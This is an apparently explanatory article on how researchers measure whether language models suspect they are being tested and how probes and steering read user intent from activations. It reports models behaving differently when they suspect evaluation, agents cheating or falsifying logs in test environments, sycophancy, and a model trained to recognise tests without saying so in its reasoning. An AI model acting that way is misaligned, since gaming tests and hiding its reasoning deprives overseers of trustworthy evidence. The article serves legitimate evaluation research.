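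A model may also flatter the user when the user is the one asking. Cheng and colleagues' prompts refer to "User A" in the third person, so the model isn't describing that person to their face. If the birdhouse's maker asks, "Why do you think I'm showing you this?", the model is addressing the person it describes. It might say that the maker cares about their craft and wants honest feedback, even if everything they wrote suggests that they want praise. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* found that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic the reply is. Long conversations may make this worse, since MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026) reports that they can lead a model to mirror the user's views. An experimenter could estimate the effect by asking the question in two copies of the same conversation, once in the user's voice and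 once about "User A", and comparing the answers.

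## Asking a model whether it suspects a test

Testers usually try to hide that they are testing. The obvious way to find out whether a model has noticed is to ask it. Psychologists have asked human participants the same question for decades, and the answers depend heavily on how and when they ask.

### What psychologists learned by asking participants

In 1962, the psychiatrist Martin Orne argued that people in an experiment look for its purpose and try to behave as a good participant would. He called the cues that reveal the purpose "demand characteristics". Orne had been looking for a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. He gave participants about 2,000 sheets of additions and told them to work until the experimenter returned. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. In another version, participants had to tear up each finished sheet before starting the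 next, and they still tended to carry on for hours. When asked about it later, they gave the task a purpose, describing it as an endurance test or something similar.

Orne recommended asking participants after an experiment what they thought it was about, but he warned that the way the question is asked can determine the answer. An experimenter who asks "You didn't realise the others were working for me, did you?" will probably hear "no". Both have a reason to prefer that answer, since the experimenter wants to keep the data and the participant doesn't want to have spoiled the study.

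Many psychologists now use a "funnel" debriefing, which starts with open questions and becomes more pointed. The experimenter might first ask what the study was about, then whether anything seemed odd, and finally whether the participant suspected that the other people in the room were actors. The question about actors comes last because it reveals the deception. A participant who mentions actors in reply to the first question must have thought of them unprompted, while one who agrees at the end may have become suspicious only when asked. However, open questions miss suspicions that participants had but didn't think to mention.

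Asking a language model each question in a separate copy of the conversation avoids these order effects. But a suspicion question (a question about whether the user is testing the model, or what the tester wants to find out) can still affect its own answer.

### Telling tests from ordinary conversations

The best-known measurements of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, come from *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, by Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, including public benchmarks, real conversations and records of AI agents at work. Models judged whether each one came from an evaluation. The researchers also asked the models what the evaluation was testing, and the models did far better than chance on both open-ended and multiple-choice versions of the question.

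The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83 on the first task, compared with 0.92 for people. AUC (also written AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

An AUC doesn't show how often a model mistakes a real conversation for a test. Suppose a model gives every test a 95% probability of being a test and every real conversation a 90% probability. Its AUC is a perfect 1, but if asked for a yes or no, it would call every conversation a test. A useful report therefore also gives the share of real conversations that the model labels as tests.

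These models are now old. In June 2026, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues repeated the task with 37 open models on 500 of the chat transcripts (*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*). Twenty-four of the models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with the 0.819 people had scored on the same kind of data. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, whereas making it ten times larger raised it by only about 0.07. Letting it reason before answering made almost no difference.

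None of the 37 models has more than 32 billion parameters, so the results are better evidence of what affects this ability than of how strong it has become.

### How often the same thought occurs in ordinary use

The strongest current models often raise the possibility of a test without being asked. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report that includes this figure, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

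To show that Mythos can distinguish tests from ordinary use, AISI would also need to know how often the same thought occurs in ordinary conversations. Suppose that 5% of a model's conversations are tests and that the thought occurs in 96% of them. If it also occurs in 90% of ordinary conversations, a conversation containing it still has only about a 5% chance of being a test. If it occurs in 5% of ordinary conversations, the chance rises to about 50%. Also, a model that considers whether a conversation is a test has not necessarily concluded that it is one.

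Estimates for ordinary use vary widely. In March 2026, OpenAI reported how often its models reason about how a task is graded or overseen, which it calls "metagaming". Reviewers confirmed such reasoning in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, and in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. If such reasoning were this rare in ordinary use of Mythos, the 96% would be very strong evidence that the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use.

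*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. The open model Qwen3.5-27B mentioned in its reasoning that someone might be evaluating it for 9.5% of prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The rate was 14.0% on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, but only 0.5% on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. The model therefore raised the possibility about 19 times as often in real conversations as in the AgentHarm tests.

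The 9.5% and OpenAI's 0.03% come from different models, with different definitions and counting methods, so neither can replace the missing figure for Mythos. WildChat is also an imperfect sample of ordinary use, because some of its users were trying to get around the model's safety training. A model that suspects those users of testing it may be right.

Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 has the same gap. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that the company found awareness of a test in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic counted only transcripts in which the model's internal states linked this awareness to a choice it made, which is a stricter standard than considering that it might be in a test. But every audit transcript is a test, so the 43% can't include false alarms.

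### When the question creates the suspicion

Asking a model directly whether it is being tested alerts it to that possibility. One participant in an online discussion of ways to measure evaluation awareness warned that this leads models to label many real prompts as tests, and wrote that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 mislabelled 70–80% of the real-world prompts in a published dataset.

The comment leaves out the wording of the question, the number of prompts, how often R1 correctly labelled actual tests, and whether the dataset's creators or the participant ran the experiment. Without these details, the figure is only a reason to measure false alarms. If the figure is right, a "yes" from R1 is weak evidence that a prompt is a test. Even if R1 answered "yes" to 95% of actual tests and 75% of real prompts, a "yes" would raise the chance that a prompt is a test only from 50% to 56%.

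Nayan and colleagues tested a milder version of the same cue. They added a line to the system prompt saying that someone was testing the model, and measured how well 35 models then distinguished tests from real use. The AUC fell for 21 models and rose for 14, with changes ranging from −0.102 to +0.077. If the cue had raised a model's suspicion by the same amount on every prompt, the AUC would not have changed, because it depends only on how the prompts are ranked. The cue must have affected some prompts more than others, so an experimenter can't correct for it by subtracting a constant.

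Mentioning a test can also change what the model does. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests when there was no introduction, 13.2% when the introduction said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Compliance fell with both introductions, so telling a model anything about its situation, not just that it is being graded, may make it more cautious. An experimenter who wants to know how a model normally behaves should therefore ask about tests only after the model has replied.

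### Recognising a format

Benchmarks have a recognisable style, with lettered options, tidy instructions and no information about the person asking. A model could score well at recognising tests by detecting this style, without inferring anything about the user's intent.

Nayan and colleagues checked this with 5,733 prompts that separate style from purpose. Both the evaluation prompts and the prompts from ordinary use include some that look like benchmark questions and some that look like casual messages. The best AUC fell to 0.622. Gemma2-9B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which had done fairly well on the chat transcripts, dropped from 0.676 and 0.644 to about 0.5. They were right about more than 90% of the evaluation prompts in benchmark style but almost none of the ordinary prompts in that style, so they must have called nearly every benchmark-style prompt a test.

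Small changes in wording can also reduce accuracy. When Nayan and colleagues replaced questions from another dataset with neutral paraphrases, 13 of 36 models became significantly less accurate.

They compared six such measures across the models, and only one of the 15 pairs was significantly related. For instance, a model's score on the chat transcripts didn't predict its score when style and purpose were separated. A single "evaluation awareness" score is therefore a poor guide to how a model would do under another method.

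Style is mostly visible in the latest message, so a model can detect it without connecting that message to earlier ones. A covert test spread over several turns may contain no multiple-choice question. The clue might be that the same user praised their birdhouse in one message and described an identical birdhouse as a friend's in another. Good results on benchmark questions don't show that a model would notice this.

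### Suspicion that the model does not mention

Reading a model's reasoning trace avoids the problems with asking, but the model may recognise a test without writing about it. Donnelly and colleagues describe an apparent case in AISI's tests of two Claude models. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified the evaluation 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned a test in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

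Opus 4.6 may have recognised more tests without mentioning them, recognised them only when asked, or been more inclined to answer "yes" whether or not it suspected a test.

To get a case with a known answer, Donnelly and colleagues built a "model organism", a model trained to have the property under study. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training discouraged the model from mentioning either the test or the symbol in its reasoning. The § was then a sign that the model had recognized a test, but a reader who didn't know what the symbol meant would miss it.

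The table shows how often the trained model produced the symbol when the system prompt identified it as one of these models. In the last two columns, the prompt also specified whether the interaction was an evaluation.

| Prompts | Reasoning notes a test question | § in the answer | § when told it is an evaluation | § when told it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 17.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
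| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common errors) | 20.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.0% | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 1.5% | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

On the exam questions, the model almost always produced the symbol, but it mentioned in only 17% of its reasoning traces that the question was a test question. Anyone relying on the traces would have missed most cases. However, Donnelly and colleagues trained the model not to mention that it recognized the test, so the result shows that a model can do this but not how common it is in other models.

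The symbol is also an imperfect sign of recognition. It appeared more often in real conversations than on HarmBench, so without further information the model seems to have relied mainly on whether a prompt looked like an exam question. Across all the benchmarks, the symbol was more likely on prompts that the original model had called test questions, but slightly less likely on those where it had suspected the user of evaluating it.

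The last two columns show that telling this model whether it was in an evaluation could easily override the evidence in the prompt. It marked 62% of real conversations when told that it was in an evaluation, four times as many as before, and almost none of the exam questions when told that it was not. A suspicion question makes no such claim, so its effect is probably smaller.

The same uncertainty arises when a model's behaviour changes during training. OpenAI tested its model o3 at different stages in a scenario that tempts an agent to falsify a log. Between a late stage of training and release, the share of runs with reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the share with misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had begun to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

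### Knowing about the test but not its purpose

A model can recognise that it is being tested without knowing what the tester wants to find out, such as whether it flatters people who show it their work. OpenAI notes that a model may recognise an alignment evaluation but wrongly conclude that it must follow every instruction to pass, when the evaluators want it to refuse the dangerous ones.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models working as agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable real use. The gap was largest in the models that most often misstated the evaluation's purpose in their reasoning.

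A model that suspects a test may behave worse than it would in real use, although the usual worry is that models behave better when watched. For example, an agent might assume that the test measures persistence and continue despite a warning that it would have heeded in real use.

Hsu and Arnesen then told the agents that they were being evaluated, which alone made no significant difference. Stating the correct purpose of the evaluation or an incorrect one shifted the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. A yes-or-no question about whether the model suspects a test would therefore miss what it infers about the test's purpose, which mattered most in these tests.

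One result from the same month seems to conflict with this. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a programming environment designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding one line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, going from 57% to 53%.

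The newer model may respond more to being tested. But the line also hints at the test's purpose, since a benchmark of behaviour is presumably meant to detect bad behaviour. A third version that mentioned a benchmark without saying what it measures would show which part of the sentence had the effect. The experiment is small and peralice calls it tentative, so it is weak evidence against the much broader finding by Hsu and Arnesen.

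### Asking about motives without mentioning tests

The participant who reported the figure for R1 had more success with another method. The experimenter lets the model reply to the prompt, then asks an open question about the user's motivation without mentioning evaluations. A model judge then decides whether the answer shows signs of suspicion. This corresponds to the first stage of a funnel debriefing.

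The participant called this the best method so far that needs no access to a model's internals, but gave no accuracy figures. A clear advantage is that any mention of a test must come from the model. Open questions can draw out such mentions. For example, GPT-4o described some users who asked trivia questions as "testing ai". The method also produces the model's account of the tester's purpose, which the experimenter can compare with the real one.

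An open question about the user's motive can miss a model's suspicion. The model may suspect a test but rank another motive higher, particularly if it has room for only one. The judge also has to interpret vague answers. "The user wants to check my understanding" could describe a researcher testing the model, or a student who doubts the previous explanation. To make the comparison fair, the experimenter would have to ask the same question in a set of ordinary conversations and count how often the model wrongly suspects a test.

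Another group of researchers tried to avoid asking the model by using a method called concept poisoning. They train a model to associate a meaningless token with an idea. If the idea is active when the model reads a prompt, the token should become slightly more probable as the first word of the reply, even if the model would never mention the idea.

In a preliminary experiment, the researchers linked the token "TTT" to Australia. They gave the model clues about a mystery animal and told it to reply only "OK". In half the prompts, one clue was that the animal is an egg-laying mammal, which points to Australia and New Guinea. The probability of "TTT" was around one in ten billion, but it distinguished the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, with an AUC of about 0.99.

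To test for evaluation awareness, they trained GPT-4.1 to associate "elm" with ordinary use and "esk" with evaluations. The training texts discussed both ideas without examples, which would have taught the model what the researchers thought a test looked like. They then compared the probabilities of the two tokens on prompts from benchmarks and from ordinary use. After they adjusted the threshold, the method classified about 65% of the prompts correctly.

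This is a modest result if the two kinds of prompt were about equally common, and adjusting the threshold may have inflated it. The training may also have contributed nothing. One of the researchers later described comparing the probabilities of the ordinary tokens "eval" and "deploy", after boosting both so that they would appear. This method apparently classified 65% of prompts correctly without any special training and 67% with it.

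Some of the apparent errors may have been mistakes in the labels. The researchers had labelled a collection of role-playing conversations by their own judgement, and the method's results did not match those labels. When they asked the model directly, its answers were less certain for these conversations than for any others. The model may have classified the conversations differently from the researchers, in which case the method's results correctly reflected the model's view.

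The researchers dropped the project, concluding that a full paper would take a lot of work and probably wouldn't produce strong enough results. They didn't name a single decisive flaw. The method requires permission to retrain the model, so it measures a modified version rather than the one people use. In related experiments, training on texts about testing made the model much more aware of evaluations in general, whichever token the researchers used.

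### A probability with reasons attached

Some models answer in detail when asked whether they suspect a test. In a dialogue posted online in 2026, a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely it was that the conversation was part of an evaluation, and told it to separate its starting estimate from the evidence.

Claude started with a 5–10% probability that it was being tested, because evaluations are a small share of all use, and ended at 30–40%. It counted the question itself as the strongest evidence for a test, along with the technical phrasing and the lack of any programming task beforehand. Its evidence against a test included a real email address and saved notes about the user's past work, such as one about a laptop that wouldn't sleep properly. Fabricating such notes would take a tester some effort.

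According to Claude's answer, its suspicion came largely from being asked about it, so the answer doesn't show whether Claude had already suspected a test.

The user then took 35% as the baseline and asked what Claude would have said in three other versions of the conversation. The last column of the table converts Claude's answers into changes in the odds of a test (the probability of a test divided by the probability of ordinary use).

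| Imagined change | Claude's estimate | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| The user has an Anthropic email address | 65% | × 3.4 |
| There are no saved notes | 55% | × 2.3 |
| The conversation opens with 20 turns of debugging | 10% | ÷ 4.8 |

The debugging example matters most here because it concerns the conversation's history. Claude said that testers get only about one useful question from each set-up, so a realistic 20-turn opening would multiply their costs by about 20, which almost none would accept. This is probably wrong, because simulated users make long conversations cheap, and a tester could also copy a real debugging session and add a question at the end. Claude's explanation may only be a plausible guess about testers.

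The estimates are also only predictions. Claude never saw the conversation with 20 turns of debugging, so the 10% it predicted may differ from the answer it would have given. An experimenter could check by building each version of the conversation and asking the same question at the end of many fresh copies. The answers would probably vary from run to run. If their standard deviation were 15 points, 20 runs of each version would give the difference between the two averages a standard error of about 5 points. That would be precise enough to detect the predicted fall from 35% to 10%, but a change of 10 points would be borderline.

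The experimenter should vary the length and content of the opening separately. If 20 turns of trivia questions lowered the estimate as much as 20 turns of debugging, Claude would be responding to length. Some changes, such as replacing the laptop fault with a printer fault, should not affect the estimate. If they did, that would cast doubt on the other effects.

Combining the changes would test whether Claude weighs evidence as it described. In its description, each item adds or subtracts a fixed number of percentage points, so a conversation with no notes and 20 turns of debugging should come out at 35 + 20 − 25 = 30%. If the items are independent, probability theory requires multiplying the odds instead, and the estimate should be about 20%.

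The experimenter also needs to vary the wording of the question, because it weighed so heavily in Claude's answer. The user's technical question could be compared with a casual "Is this a test?" and with an open question about why the user is writing. The follow-up questions also pressed Claude to revise its answer. The user invited Claude to admit to being overconfident or underconfident and asked it to consider how often evaluators send prompts like this one. Claude's estimate then rose to 45%, and its reply described the earlier estimate as underconfident. Running the same conversation with a neutral follow-up would show how much of that change came from the invitation.

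Claude's estimates could pass all these checks and still be wrong about who is testing it. To check their accuracy, the experimenter would need many conversations already known to be tests or not, and about 35% of those that Claude rates at 35% should be tests. Conversations may be difficult to classify this way. The user in this dialogue was probing Claude's reasoning, perhaps out of curiosity, with no formal evaluation in mind. Claude itself remarked that it could hardly tell a researcher asking for fun from one running a structured test.

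A less formal experiment suggests that models weigh the latest message against the rest of the conversation. Its author told Claude to begin each reply with a number from 1 to 9 for how much the exchange looked like an evaluation, then slipped occasional benchmark-style questions into a friendly chat. In its reasoning, Claude reliably identified these questions, but it rated them inconsistently. Sometimes it noted that a question looked like an evaluation, then chose 1 because the question was part of a conversation.

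## Reading intent from a model's internal activations

Asking a model about the user can change the answer, because the question becomes part of the conversation. Researchers can instead examine the internal activations of an open model, one whose weights anyone can download. Activations are the numbers the model computes to predict its next word. The main methods are linear probes and steering, both of which Cheng and colleagues used.

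### How probes and steering work

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, typically a few thousand, which the later layers build on. To look for intent, a researcher takes messages whose intent is already known, runs each one through the model, and records the list at one layer, often for the last token before the reply. Call this list h. A linear probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

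p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the user wants, for example, praise. Training adjusts w and b to fit the known intents and leaves the language model unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on new messages.

A probe can be highly accurate without detecting intent. If it has more weights than there are training messages, it can usually fit the training labels perfectly, even if those labels are random. Its accuracy on new messages can come from a single word, such as "blunt" in every request for criticism. A careful test therefore uses wordings absent from training, and compares the probe with one trained on shuffled labels and with a classifier that only counts words.

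Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it to answer. For example, a probe could probably also detect whether a question about pensions contains a typing error, though the model may give the same advice either way.

Steering comes closer to testing for use. While the model writes, the researcher adds a direction v to its activations:

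h′ = h + αv

The direction can be the probe's weights or the difference between the average activations for two groups of messages, and α sets the strength. If adding the "wants praise" direction makes replies more congratulatory, that direction can influence them. A strong push in any direction can disrupt a model, so the researcher also needs to try random directions of the same length. Even if those don't have the same effect, the model may not rely on the "wants praise" direction without steering.

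### The birdhouse messages

Kwon wrote pairs of messages like the two about the birdhouse for 60 objects. The messages in a pair differ only in their opening clause, which has eight phrasings for each intent, recognition or evaluation. The probe was trained on seven pairs of phrasings and tested on messages that used the eighth.

In Qwen-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, the probe classified every held-out message correctly at layer 24 of 36. A classifier using word counts got 48% right, and the best probe with shuffled labels got 56%. At layer 6, the probe was only 74% accurate. When Kwon gave each intent its own vocabulary, the probe was 100% accurate even at layer 6. The slower rise in the main experiment suggests that the model computes the intent over several layers rather than just carrying a telltale word forward.

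The messages in which the user wants evaluation contain an instruction ("Be blunt"), while the others don't, so the probe might have detected only whether a message contained an instruction. To test this, Kwon rewrote the recognition messages as requests, such as "please just celebrate this with me". The probe was still right at least 90% of the time in four models, compared with 69% for word counts. It also reached 99% in versions of two models not yet trained as assistants, so this ability seems to come from learning to continue text.

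In a harder version, the sender never states a preference. Someone who mentions that the object is "a birthday present for my mom" supposedly wants appreciation, and someone who mentions their portfolio supposedly wants scrutiny. The probe was right 87% to 95% of the time across six models, compared with 65% for predictions based on word counts.

Presents are also a warmer subject than portfolios, so Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for both intents. A probe trained on the warm messages classified 63% to 83% of the neutral ones correctly, and one trained on the neutral messages classified 75% to 80% of the warm ones correctly. Warmth therefore can't explain the whole result. But Llama-8B's 63% isn't far above the 50% expected by chance, so much of what the probe learned from that model's warm messages didn't carry over to the neutral ones.

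The labels for the implied intents are guesses about what typical people would want, because Kwon wrote the messages and no real sender confirmed the intent. Someone making a birdhouse for their mother might want to hear about a flaw before wrapping it. The probe may have found an association between presents and praise, which would mean that the model represents a plausible guess about what the sender wants.

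### From representing an intent to acting on it

Kwon then checked whether the replies honoured a wish for recognition by neither giving nor offering unrequested feedback. The table shows how often they did, by default and when Kwon steered the model towards recognition. The probe was 100% accurate on the stated intents in all six models.

| Model | Wish honoured by default | Wish honoured when steered |
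|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

Kwon concludes that all six models represent the intent but that three of them often fail to act on it. The difference between those three and the others is less clear than this suggests. Qwen-32B, which Kwon did not steer, honoured the wish 78% of the time, and Qwen-3B did so 65% of the time. With 60 messages per model, those rates are hard to tell apart.

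The failing models' replies clearly depend on the opening clause, though less than they should. These models gave or offered feedback on 35% to 43% of the messages where the user wanted recognition, and on 68% to 80% of those where the user wanted evaluation. Kwon's description of them as discarding the intent is therefore too strong.

Kwon measured the rise from 65% to 98% on the first 40 tokens or so of each reply, and it also looks less impressive in longer replies. In a separate run on 24 messages, steered Qwen-3B offered feedback in 3 replies when they stopped at 45 tokens and in 17 when they ran to 100, so steering mostly delayed the feedback in this model.

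In the two Qwen models that failed by default, steering also reduced how often users who had asked for criticism got feedback on their messages, from 77% to 7% in one model and from 80% to 12% in the other. The steered models congratulated nearly everyone, so they weren't responding better to what users wanted.

Kwon argues that the direction doesn't simply suppress feedback, by comparing it with a second direction that separates replies with feedback from those without. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.09 to 0.13. But Kwon estimated the second direction from few replies and calls it noisy, and noise pushes a cosine towards zero. Random directions are a better check. Steering Qwen-3B towards evaluation rather than recognition changed the number of replies with feedback by 14 out of 24. None of 48 random directions changed it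 by that much, although the largest change was 13.

Stating the sender's intent explicitly in the prompt worked about as well as steering, raising Qwen-3B's rate to 93%. A vaguer instruction, to "consider what this person is looking for", lowered the rate to 45%. Kwon thinks the model took this as permission to help.

Results for other kinds of intent were mixed. When users wanted either to vent or to get a solution, steering raised the share of Qwen-3B's replies that honoured a wish to vent from 70% to 98%, but word counts alone were enough to identify 79% of the messages. When users implied that they wanted either support or help, the probe was right 71% to 86% of the time, compared with 57% for word counts, but steering along random directions changed the replies about as much as steering along the learned one. The evidence that a model's representation of intent can affect its reply therefore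 comes mainly from one contrast, tested in open models much smaller than those most people use.

Kwon's results don't show that a model can use earlier turns, because the deciding clause is in the same message as the closing words. An experimenter could move the clause into an earlier turn, put unrelated messages in between, and see whether the same probe still classifies the intent.

### A property that is readable but has little effect

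For some properties, probes work but steering has almost no effect. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) studied how gambling gains and losses affect later risk-taking in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open (a "paper" loss) and less after one they have settled. The study tested whether the model represents this difference and uses it when choosing how much to bet.

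Walsh and Barkett took 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the outcome was open or settled, and computed the difference between the two groups' average activations at layer 18. The resulting direction ranked the settled version higher 91% of the time on 756 new pairs, and 81% of the time on prompts that asked for a bet or an investment decision.

The researchers then steered the model along this direction at five strengths while it chose wagers between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change in the wager was zero at every strength. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when they steered towards "settled", but it also rose by 12 francs when they steered the opposite way, which should have lowered it if the direction controlled the wager.

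Wagers rose by 84 francs for each standard deviation increase in a prompt's reading along the direction, but this simple correlation is misleading on its own. When Walsh and Barkett controlled for other differences between the prompts, such as the setting and the amount at stake, the increase fell to 5 francs and was not statistically significant.

The failure may partly reflect the experiment's method, which used one layer and a difference between averages. Kwon found that this kind of direction didn't work in Qwen-3B at layer 24, even though the probe there was perfect, and succeeded only with the probe's weights at a later layer. Gemma may therefore use the distinction between open and settled outcomes in a way that this direction misses. But the experiment shows that a direction can track a property on new prompts and still give almost no control over the behaviour it should affect. The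 experiment tested a property of a bet, but the same gap could arise for a user's intent.

### When the user changes partway through

A probe can also follow a conversation turn by turn. The 2025 post *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* used one to measure how quickly Llama-3.2 3B's activations reflect a change of user. The probe classified users as children, adolescents, adults or older adults. Its 600 training conversations came from a 2024 project that read users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations, displayed the results on a dashboard, and let people correct them.

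In each test conversation, the first two user messages suited one age group and the next three suited another. The users announced the change in 48 conversations and didn't in another 48. The probe's reading matched the new user almost at once after an announcement, and within two turns on average without one.

The author takes this as evidence that the model adapts quickly. But the messages are full of stereotyped words. A child asks about a teddy bear that might be a pirate, and then an adult asks for a memo about project deadlines. The author also found that "I like dinosaurs and eating candy" is enough for the probe to classify a user as a child. A reading based only on the topic of the latest message would change just as quickly, so the speed doesn't show that the model combines information across turns. A neutral final message, such as a request for a book recommendation, would test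 this better, because only the earlier turns could reveal the user's age.

The measure of speed is also generous, because the author added turns only until the probe's reading matched the new age group. A brief match therefore counts even if the next reading would be wrong. The probe registered changes to an adolescent user immediately in every conversation. That could mean the model is good at recognising adolescents, or that the probe tends to classify a mixture of childish and adult messages as adolescent.

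When asked which age group the user belonged to, the model overwhelmingly answered "child", whoever the user was. The author concludes that the model has information about the user's age that it can't easily report. That may be true, but the test favoured "child" because it came first in the list of options and the author counted the first group when an answer named several. The model also did badly when it had to reply with a random code word for the right age group. The scoring rule can't explain that result, though the task may be hard for a model this small.

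Steering the model towards the correct age group improved its answers in both tasks. This is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, since adding the "adult" direction would make "adult" a more likely answer even if the model had inferred nothing about the user.

All the turn-by-turn readings also assume that a direction means the same thing throughout a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where it doesn't. The researchers trained a classifier on the activations of Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, then replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious. The classifier still worked on basic science questions, but on questions about the conversation's topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, it began to rank false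 answers as more factual than true ones.

The model's own accuracy on the questions about consciousness also fell, from 86% to 36%, so the activations may have reflected the role it was playing. In some conversations, steering along the same direction had opposite effects at different points. These results concern factual claims, and a direction for "wants praise" may be more stable. But an experimenter who trains a probe on single messages should check it on labelled examples from later turns before using it to track a user's intent.

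### From constructed cues to real conversations

Kwon's messages and the age conversations all contain deliberately inserted cues. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes trained on such cues work on other messages. They placed statements about the user in front of ordinary requests and trained probes for 13 attributes, including education, emotional state and whether the user's intent was benign. In three open models, the probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar messages, but between 0.39 and 0.43 on a collection of real chats and adversarial prompts.

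This drop is a reason for caution about Kwon's result, whose main check outside the templates was 23 messages that Kwon wrote by hand. However, part of the drop may come from a change in the labels. The constructed messages were labeled with the cue itself, while the real chats were labeled with the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the user. On the real chats, a probe could be right about the user and still be marked wrong for disagreeing with the model. Probes trained on these answers, like the classifiers that Cheng and colleagues trained on stated assumptions, measure agreement with a model's answers about the user.

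Holmov and colleagues also trained a compressed, 128-number representation of the user for both reading and steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with it changed the model's answer about the user to the intended one 78% of the time, compared with 21% for steering the original activations. Steering the representation of intent also affected how often the model declined requests, so it influenced more than answers about the user. But targeting one attribute also changed answers about the other 12 attributes 37% of the time.

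Most users' representations were close to the average representation, which the probes classified as a middle-income European man with benign intent. This resembles the "average user" that Liu and colleagues think models default to. The resemblance is only suggestive, because activations in these models tend to share a large component across users, and the probes had high confidence only for the benign intent.

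In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a language model, called a decoder, to answer questions about the original model's activations. They tested it on real multi-turn chats whose users had reported their gender. For Llama-3.1 8B, the decoder identified the user's gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the original model directly. Both figures are low for a question with two common answers.

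The decoder did better, at 73%, when predicting the gender the model assumed rather than the user's real gender. Choi and colleagues identified the model's assumption by adding a request for a made-up biography or obituary of the user and noting the gender it chose. This method avoids asking the model to describe its assumptions and ties the decoder's reading to the model's behavior. One could test intent similarly, by checking whether a draft reply contains praise or criticism.

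They also found that activations from a single middle layer were often enough for reading, but reliable steering required a decoder that used all the layers. This is another reason to doubt that Walsh and Barkett tested steering fairly, since they used only a single layer.

### Evidence from larger models

Only the companies that build the leading commercial models can see their activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Unlike a probe, this method doesn't require the researcher to choose in advance which property to look for.

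It helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one Russian case, the descriptions indicated that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker well before it began its reply. The researchers then looked for a cause and found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The model had inferred something about the user from irrelevant cues and acted on it. The reply alone would not have shown why it was in the wrong language.

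The descriptions also contain false statements, such as references to text that isn't in the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. They could check these patterns only for claims about the text, not for descriptions of what the model thinks the user wants, which could be plausible guesses by the copy that writes them. In the Russian case, the training data provided independent support.

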